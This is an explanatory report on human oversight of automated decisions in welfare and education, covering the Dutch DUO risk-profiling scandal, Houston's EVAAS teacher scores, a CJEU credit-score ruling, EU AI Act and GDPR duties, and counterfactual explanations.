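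DUO had no figures on students' origins that could have revealed the pattern. Journalists uncovered it in June 2023 by asking lawyers about their clients. The journalists found that 367 of the 376 students whom the lawyers had helped in these cases (97.6%) had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that DUO engaged to examine the process. This was a strong reason to investigate, but it did not measure how unequal the checks were, because it covered only students with a lawyer, who may differ from those who accept a penalty or find no lawyer. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the government had immediately decided that DUO must stop using the risk model.

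Early estimates of students' origins relied on surnames. Statistics Netherlands later supplied data on migration background, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, which covers more than 250,000 students, used it to confirm the disparities for students with a non-European background. The study also tests a method for finding such bias when an agency, like DUO at the time, has no data on demographic groups.

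### What people added to the score

DUO used the score to select students. Its staff then decided which of them to investigate further, and inspectors visited addresses. The evidence suggests that these people did not correct the score's bias. If they had, the students who received visits would have been a fairer selection than the students with high scores.

The consultancy PwC investigated the process for the government. The cabinet's response, Ministerie van OCW's *kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, quotes PwC's finding that applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background were probably checked more often than expected from the risk profile. Later data on individual students support this finding. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), inspectors visited students of non-European descent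 more often than others even when their risk of fraud was low.

The second finding compares students whom the algorithm had rated as low risks, so their scores can hardly explain why some of them got more visits. Much of the difference must have arisen later in the process. This does not show that staff deliberately picked students by origin, and the investigations did not find direct discrimination. A working rule could have had the same effect. For example, DUO used to exempt students in shared student houses from checks. If students with a migration background were less likely to live in such houses, the exemption would have left more of them on the list.

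The Polish clerks hardly changed the software's results, whereas DUO's staff had real discretion and the outcome was still worse for the students the score had already disadvantaged. The DUO staff's override rate would have looked better than the Polish clerks', but they didn't know the overall effect of their choices. An employee who decides on one address at a time cannot see that the visits as a whole fall on one group, and their managers could not see it either because they had no data on students' origin.

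On 1 March 2024, the minister concluded that indirect discrimination had occurred and apologised on behalf of the cabinet (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). The apology covered the checks as a whole, including the ministry's and DUO's lack of care in setting up and maintaining them.

### When checks seem to confirm the score

Algorithm Audit called DUO's risk profile "effective and simple". A profile's effectiveness is hard to establish if most of the evidence comes from people whom the profile selected. If 4% of high-scoring students and 4% of low-scoring students claimed the grant wrongly, the score would be useless. But an agency that checked 900 high-scoring students and 100 low-scoring ones would still find about 36 offenders in the first group and 4 in the second. An official who saw only the case files would think the score worked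 very well, because nine out of ten detected offenders had a high score.

The agency could avoid this mistake by comparing the share of checks that find misuse, which is 4% in both groups. But 100 checks are too few for a reliable comparison, because chance could easily produce one offender or eight instead of four. If the agency checks no low-scoring students, it can't make this comparison at all. And if it uses the number of detected offenders to set next year's risk factors, it will send even more inspectors to the group it already checks most.

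Even the share of checks that find misuse can mislead if inspectors know whom the system suspects. An inspector who finds a tidy room with few clothes may assume that a low-scoring student's laundry is at their parents' house, but that a high-scoring student lives with their parents. If this suspicion leads inspectors to accuse 2% of the honest students in the high-scoring group, the apparent rate of misuse there rises from 4% to about 6%. The score then seems to predict fraud, although the inspectors' errors produced the whole difference.

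One remedy is to check some students at random and hide the score from the inspectors. Random checks send inspectors to the homes of more students whom nobody has reason to suspect, but they provide an estimate of misuse that does not depend on the score. PwC and Algorithm Audit both found that DUO had not sufficiently evaluated its process.

In at least one system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* by Foxglove, a campaign group that spent three years seeking the details. The caseworkers therefore have no score to defer to, and the department can compare what they find in the two groups.

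Another DWP tool looks for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the tool had flagged as high-risk, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. This count of confirmed cases is not enough to judge how well the tool and the staff performed, because it leaves out how many flagged requests were honest and how much fraud went unflagged. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* puts fraud and error on these advances in 2024/25 at between £0 and £60 million. That range is too wide for the department to tell whether the tool and its reviewers are catching most of the fraud or almost none of it.

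## The EU AI Act and the GDPR: what the law asks of the human reviewer

Two EU laws govern human review of a machine's output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions, so an organisation may need to show that a human was meaningfully involved. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems and lists what the overseers must be able to do. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the school or agency that uses it. Neither law specifies how many of the machine's errors a reviewer must catch.

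### Four uses in education that make a system high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. In the current text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, four of them concern education:

- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
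- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of AI systems that are and are not high-risk. High-risk admission systems include software that assigns children to schools by address and capacity, and software that decides who qualifies for a scholarship. A chatbot that explains a university's entry requirements is not high-risk, because it does not influence who gets in. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

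Marking software is high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade, but not if it only gives students feedback while they learn. The Commission considers a learning assistant high-risk if it gives feedback but also writes reports that teachers use to decide grades. Placement software includes tools that recommend a beginners' or an advanced class, and tools that sort children with special needs into programmes.

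The rule on cheating covers supervised tests, for example when software analyses a student's face or keystrokes during an online exam. It does not cover plagiarism checks on homework. The Commission excludes these checks because nobody monitors the student live, which makes them less intrusive. A false accusation of plagiarism is still just as harmful as one made during a supervised test.

The Commission states that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. If an engine gives a history essay 11 marks out of 20, the engine is high-risk whether the 11 goes straight into the grade or an examiner confirms it first. This rule is sensible because human involvement can have little effect. Clerks were involved in every case handled by Poland's profiling software, but they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

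Some harmful systems also fall outside the Act because they do not count as AI. The Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. It would probably not cover Ofqual's grading formula or DUO's simple risk profile. The GDPR does not have this gap, because its rule on automated decisions covers spreadsheets as well as neural networks.

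### Exemptions for tools that check or prepare

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

| Condition | Example that the Commission considers exempt |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Calculating a student's weighted average from existing grades |
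| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
| It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Flagging a teacher who suddenly gives low grades for work that used to earn high ones |
| It performs a preparatory task | Suggesting questions with which a teacher can judge whether a student is ready for a course |

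A tool that looks for odd patterns in finished marking can therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, within limits set by the Commission. The human must have completed the assessment, and the tool may only compare it with earlier ones. A person must then review the flagged cases thoroughly, taking into account what the original marker considered. The tool must not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.

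An automated scoring engine does exactly that, because it learns to mark from human marks. Suppose an examiner gives the history essay 14, and the board then runs the engine as a check. The engine outputs 11, and the gap triggers a second human marking. The engine has proposed its own assessment, although few would call this arrangement dangerous, and it resembles the "check score" used for the GRE. The board could argue that the engine improves completed work, since the draft allows tools that flag errors in such work. But the draft also rules out improvements that change a person's legal or economic position, and a new mark can deprive a student of a university place, so a cautious board would treat the engine as high-risk.

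Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless parts. Software that converts scanned documents into text would often count as procedural. But if its output feeds a marking engine and the two together influence the mark, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. This is the right result for the garbled history essay.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. The Commission expects that systems in education will often do this. The rule also protects teachers, since software that flags unusual grades for review can be exempt only if it does not evaluate the teachers who gave them, which would be profiling.

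One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this rule. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online test and uses an AI system to check. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission considers the system exempt because it improves the invigilator's completed work. But judging someone's behaviour from their keystrokes looks very much like profiling. The invigilator has also not completed anything yet, since a suspicion is the start of an investigation. The report could easily strengthen a mistaken suspicion.

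The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons, register the system and show the documents to the authorities if they ask.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

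Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A provider of marking software might tell examiners that the engine is unreliable on very short essays and show them a warning when the converted text contains many non-words.

Reviewers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions in particular systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which includes an engine that suggests marks. A provider could meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, which would not change what the examiner does, or with a screen that makes the examiner enter a mark before seeing the suggested one.

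Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available tools. An examiner should know, for example, whether a confidence of 90% means that nine out of ten such marks match a senior examiner's.

The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which the Polish clerks formally had.

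Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system safely, through a "stop" button or something similar. An exam board could suspend a batch when several garbled scripts turn up, then re-mark the affected essays. The stop control is more useful if the board can apply it to one subject or one exam, rather than having to scrap every grade in the country as Ofqual did in 2020.

The list in Article 14 omits time, workload and incentives, which determined much of what happened in the Polish job centres.

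It also does not require anyone to check each output. Such a rule does exist for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border control. There is no equivalent rule for marks, so a board could probably comply by having people monitor the engine and re-mark a sample.

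### What the school or agency must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the school or agency. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and act if risks or serious incidents arise. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative.

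Under Article 14, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. Hiding the engine's mark until the examiner has entered one is a job for the provider, because an exam board usually cannot rewrite the software. Giving examiners enough time per essay is up to the board. If the provider's instructions require examiners to read every scan in full, the board has to organise the work accordingly. But the provider has a commercial reason to leave that requirement out, because the product saves less money if people must review its marks slowly.

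In *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, a legal analysis of the AI Act in universities, Colonna (2025) expects much of the deployer's work to fall to teachers. They would have to learn how the system works, follow its instructions for use and verify its marks, which might take as long as marking by hand. They could also lose the insight they gain from marking into how their students learn. A university can avoid this only by including the checking time when it calculates what the software will save.

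Article 4 separately covers employees' general knowledge of AI. It used to require organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the EU weakened this duty in 2026, and organisations now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The people overseeing a high-risk system must still be competent and trained.

A school can also take on the provider's duties without developing anything. If it uses a general chatbot to set final grades, and the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses, the school changes the chatbot's intended purpose. Under the general part of the Commission's draft guidelines, the school may then count as the provider of a high-risk system. A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot is unlikely to know this.

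Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. Colonna warns that it could become a box-ticking exercise, partly because universities may lack the expertise to do it well. It could still have helped at DUO, because asking which students the risk factors might disadvantage would have given DUO a reason to collect the missing figures on origin.

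### When a confirmed mark is still an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Colonna, the right applies only when an individual decision is based exclusively on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A final grade that decides a university place would probably be significant enough, while a mark in a weekly quiz would not.

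Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis for exam marks, because a student who needs the qualification can hardly refuse. A public exam board would therefore normally need a law authorising such decisions. If it relied on a contract or consent, it would have to let the student obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

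Under Article 22, a human can be involved before or after the decision. Meaningful involvement beforehand takes the case outside the article, while intervention afterwards is a remedy for someone already subject to an automated decision. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim that a human was meaningfully involved beforehand. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a routine sign-off does not count, and that the reviewer should be competent to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

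The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about their data and score, but it declined to disclose the details of its calculation. It argued that it only supplied information and that customers such as banks made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

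The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in the protection, because the bank would take the decision without being able to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have taken a decision.

Suppose a teacher sees the engine's mark beside every essay and confirms it 98% of the time. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a school is responsible for both its software and its teachers, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller here. But the Court's reasoning does not depend only on that separation. If a bank employee's refusal does not prevent the score from counting as the decision, it is hard to see why a teacher's routine click would prevent the engine's mark from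 counting as one.

The 98% alone does not prove that the teacher draws strongly on the engine. A teacher who marks every essay before seeing the engine's mark might also agree with it 98% of the time, simply because the engine is good. What matters is how far the engine's mark changes the teacher's. A school could find out by dividing similar essays at random between teachers who see the engine's mark and teachers who do not. Imagine that, per 1,000 essays, teachers who mark blind differ from the engine by two marks or more on 200, and those who see its mark differ on only 20. Then

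1 − 20/200 = 90%

of the disagreements have disappeared. The teachers are clearly drawing on the engine, although this doesn't show that their marks have become worse, since some of the 180 lost disagreements may have been their own mistakes. If both groups differed on about 20 essays, there would be little sign of influence, and the school could defend the teachers' involvement much more easily.

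A board that re-marks a sample of 10,000 out of 100,000 essays may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act if the sample finds faults reliably. But no human is involved in the other 90,000 students' results, so the board may still need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 in a separate package of amendments to EU data law. The article would state when organisations may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That clarification would mainly help businesses such as lenders, and would matter less to a public exam board that relies on a law rather than a contract. The proposal would not settle when a human's involvement is real enough to keep a decision outside the article. The UK has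 already replaced its own version of Article 22.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for the systems in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the EU did so mainly because the technical standards on how providers can comply and the national bodies that will supervise them were both late.

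Many systems will have even longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A private testing company could therefore keep using an unchanged engine from 2026 and never come under Article 14, while a ministry with the same engine would have until 2030.

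Guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the consultation. The draft explains which systems are high-risk, but the Commission left the question of how to oversee them to future guidelines. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

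The delay does not affect the GDPR. Until December 2027, a student in the EU who objects that nobody really reviewed a mark given by a machine has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Awareness without a test

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, and seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find it odd that the article names no others, since overseers are also prone to biases such as anchoring. They also object that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias arises at the deployer, where the overseers work. Motivation and working conditions contribute to the bias, as well as design.

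Their other objection is that enforcement would be difficult. To prove that overseers relied too much on a system, an authority must usually know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. Checking whether the manual contains a warning is much easier. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, so an authority that checked only for the warning would learn almost nothing about the quality of the oversight.

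*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input without a clear standard for it. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in the process, and afterwards blame that person for the errors.

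Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This would probably have done more at DUO than better reviewers could, because the agency would have had to explain in advance why vocational students should get the highest risk factor, instead of leaving inspectors to deal with the consequences at each address.

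Colonna, writing about universities, similarly concludes that there is little guidance on how to judge whether oversight under the AI Act is effective, and that authorities may simply check whether providers have followed the technical standards. Most providers of high-risk systems in education will also assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner.

The case for flexible duties is that oversight has to fit very different settings. Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A national exam board can employ specialists to study its AI system, but a village school running a placement test cannot. The EU legislature reasoned similarly when it weakened the AI literacy duty, finding that strict obligations would not suit every organisation and would burden small firms most. Colonna also accepts that some flexibility may be necessary for innovation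 and to keep compliance manageable. A fixed target could even backfire. If the law required reviewers to catch 80% of errors, a board could meet the target by testing them on obvious mistakes.

These are good reasons not to put a single pass mark in the law, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. The AI Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance. Those tests measure the system, mostly before it goes on sale, so they provide little evidence of how well an examiner catches errors after hours of confirming marks. A large deployer, such as an exam board, could test this directly by planting wrong marks among the real ones. If examiners caught 12 out of 40, the detection rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the board should not rely on examiners to catch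 most errors.

Testing reviewers with planted errors also avoids much of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, at least in marking, because senior examiners can agree on the right mark beforehand. The method works less well for cases like the Polish profiles, for which the ministry never defined a correct answer. In such cases, Green's demand for a justification before the system goes into use is more helpful than any test of the clerks. Requiring public approval is reasonable for a system that sorts a country's unemployed or sets its exam grades, but it would be excessive for every piece of school software.

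## What a person must be told to contest a decision: Houston's teachers and an Austrian credit score

When reviewers miss an error, often only the person it harms can still catch it. Students and employees know things about their own cases that reviewers don't, but they can use that knowledge only if they learn what the system did with their data. In Houston, Texas, teachers sued their school district in 2014 over a performance score they could not check. In Austria, a woman spent years trying to find out why a credit agency had rated her a bad risk. Courts sided with both on the main point but set different standards for how much a person needs to see.

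### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. This kind of rating, called a value-added measure, is appealing because a teacher whose pupils start far behind can still do well if the pupils catch up. Houston licensed a system called EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System) from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how it worked.

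In outline, EVAAS compared the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 was rated "well below" expectations, one between −1 and 1 showed no detectable difference, and one at 2 or more was "well above". For a teacher with an EVAAS score of −3, a standard error of 1.4 gives an index of −2.14 and a rating of "well below", while a standard error of 1.6 gives an index of −1.88 and a rating of only "below". It makes sense to take uncertainty into account, but the cut-off lets tiny differences change a teacher's rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

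The score made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% the year after. The rest came from human judgements of the teacher's classroom practice and professional conduct. The teachers alleged that supervisors had to make their ratings of classroom practice agree with the EVAAS score. The district denied such a policy, and the court found the evidence too mixed to settle the question. If the teachers were right, the supervisors' ratings repeated the score when they should have been a check on it.

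In 2012, the district made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as ineffective using EVAAS. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the next few years for which the court had figures. The district evaluated principals and other administrators on whether it met this goal, so the people best placed to defend a good teacher with a bad score had a reason not to. This clearly fails the condition Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

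### A score that nobody could recompute

SAS treated its code and calculations as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by forcing it to disclose the method. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them.

Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results and a list of the pupils linked to them. The district conceded that teachers could not recompute their scores from this information. The teachers' expert could not do so either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

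Even a proven mistake would not have been corrected promptly. The district told teachers that correcting a score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The court called this a "house-of-cards fragility". Because the scores depended on each other, a teacher could not confirm one score without the data behind all of them. Publishing the code alone would therefore not have let teachers confirm their scores, and publishing the data would have exposed the test results of thousands of children.

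### What the court held, and how the case ended

The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and for most of these teachers a job under contract counted as property. The federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in 1970 that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Texas law also gave teachers a generous hearing, where they could bring a representative, question witnesses and present evidence. But they had no way to test the number that was the main evidence against them.

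The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. They could question the laboratory's director but could not have their urine samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge thought the teachers were in one respect even worse off, because a drug test detects a physical substance, while EVAAS is supposed to measure "effectiveness" by a method that experts dispute.

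The district replied that a hearing officer was free to disregard the score. The judge found this hard to believe because the district defined ineffective teachers by that score and had set a target for getting rid of them. Hearing officers also lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access because, like the teachers, they could not check the calculation.

In May 2017, the judge concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The ruling rejected the district's request to throw out the due process claim without a trial, but did not decide the case. The judge reasoned that if a public agency bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy without forcing disclosure of the trade secret, which here was SAS's code.

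The teachers lost their other claims, that EVAAS was biased against teachers of certain classes and so volatile that using it was irrational. The judge held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The right to due process therefore protected teachers against errors in calculating their scores, but not against the use of a score that measured teaching badly. That protection would not have helped the English student in 20th place, whose fail was correctly calculated.

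The two sides settled in October 2017. Ravitch (2017), in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, reproduces the union's announcement that the district would no longer dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently check or contest. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system. The term the union announced is narrower, because it covers only dismissals and would allow scores that teachers could check. The district said it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

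### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

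The agency had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In 2019, an Austrian federal court found that this description was too general for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The description also seemed to be untrue, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, while the actual assessment implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The agency supplied nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

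CK sued again, and a court in Vienna asked an expert what information she would need. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also disclose other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. CK could then have recomputed her score, which is close to what the Houston judge demanded for the teachers.

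The Vienna court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The agency cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and if its real assessment differed from the one it showed her, the agency must explain the difference.

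The word "actually" matters here, because it rules out a clear post-hoc explanation that misdescribes how the system produced the result.

The Court also ruled that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision. In recognising the right and linking it to contesting decisions, the Court went further than some lawyers had expected. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation and did not explicitly link the information people receive to their right to contest.

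The ruling did not give CK a right to everything on the expert's list. She can use her general right of access to check whether the agency's data about her is correct. If part of the explanation contains other people's data or what the agency considers a trade secret, the agency must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

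In Houston, nobody independent could examine the whole method. The European procedure at least gives the disputed material to an independent authority or court, which also suits scores that depend on other people's data. It works only if that authority or court has the expertise and time to understand a scoring system. CK won her case in 2019 but waited more than five years for the Court's answer, which settled what the agency had to tell her but not whether it had scored her correctly.

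### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to solely automated decisions, which the *SCHUFA* judgment interpreted broadly. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the system must be on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, excluding those in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the affected person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

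If these conditions hold, the deployer must, on request, give the person clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the history essay, the exam board might have to disclose that an engine proposed 11 marks and an examiner confirmed them, and say which criteria the essay failed to meet. Annex III also lists systems that evaluate workers, so a teacher in the EU could use Article 86 to request an explanation of a score like Houston's, if the software counted as AI.

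EU or national law can create exceptions to this right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when a person can get the explanation under the GDPR. BEUC argues that the Court's standard for a meaningful explanation should apply to both laws, because both use the word "meaningful" and serve a similar purpose.

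Article 86 also does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. BEUC proposes that people first obtain the explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the authority that supervises the AI Act. The student could discover in this way that nobody had overseen the engine. But that complaint concerns compliance with the Act, so the student would still need an ordinary appeal to raise the 11 to a 14. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, which would help people who do not know that AI played a part.

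The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not include Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right takes effect only from the later date.

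### "The result would have differed if..."

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if the income had been £45,000. The general form is:

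The system returned score p because variables V had the values v. If their values had been v′ and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned p′.

Ideally, the change from v to v′ is as small as possible. The method works even for a neural network that nobody can interpret, because the bank only needs to find inputs that produce a different output. It also reveals little about the model, which protects trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

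Those aims can require different information. Suppose a college publishes its rule for admission to a course:

Score = 0.5 × exam + 0.3 × coursework + 0.2 × interview

Applicants need 65 points. Lena has 68 in the exam, 74 for coursework and 55 for the interview, so her score should be 34 + 22.2 + 11 = 67.2, and the college should admit her. But a clerk types 47 instead of 74 for the coursework. The software calculates 34 + 14.1 + 11 = 59.1 and rejects her.

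The college's software looks for the smallest change in any one mark that would have got Lena in. She was 5.9 points short, which she could have made up with 12 more marks in the exam, 20 in coursework or 30 in the interview. The letter tells her that she would have got a place with 80 in the exam. This correctly describes the software's calculation, but Lena may spend a year preparing to retake an exam in which she had already done well enough.

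If the letter also gives her total of 59.1, Lena can put her own marks into the published rule, get 67.2 and see that something is wrong. The 8.1-point difference could come from an error of 27 marks in coursework, 16.2 in the exam or 40.5 in the interview. If all marks are whole numbers and only one is wrong, she can work out that it is the coursework mark.

A counterfactual can sometimes also expose an error. Wachter and colleagues point out that an applicant who learns that a low income led to the refusal can object that the income on file is wrong. Lena would have noticed the mistake if her letter had said that she was rejected because her coursework mark was 47 and she needed 67. But the software chose the exam because it required the smallest change, and the size of the change doesn't indicate which entry is likely to be wrong. A list of her three recorded marks would have been more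 useful to her than the counterfactual she received.

### Objections to counterfactuals

Even as advice, a counterfactual depends on choices that the person never sees. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that the "smallest" change depends on how one compares different quantities. They imagine a lender that, based on its data, treats $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job, and a competitor that uses its own data to set the figure at $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get the loan with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. Neither lender knows which would be easier for this applicant, but the first counts the $8,000 as 1.6 years and advises staying in the job, while the second counts it as 0.8 years and advises earning more.

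Following the advice can also backfire. Someone who changes jobs to earn more resets their length of employment, which may have counted in their favour without their knowing. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time they reapply. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a certain period, and that people should receive several. But Barocas and colleagues note that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, and the method would then no longer protect trade secrets.

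Some decisions may have no short explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between "necessary reasons", which are concise but do not exist for every decision, and "sufficient reasons", which always exist but can be very numerous. It also finds that both are generally intractable to compute, except in restricted settings.

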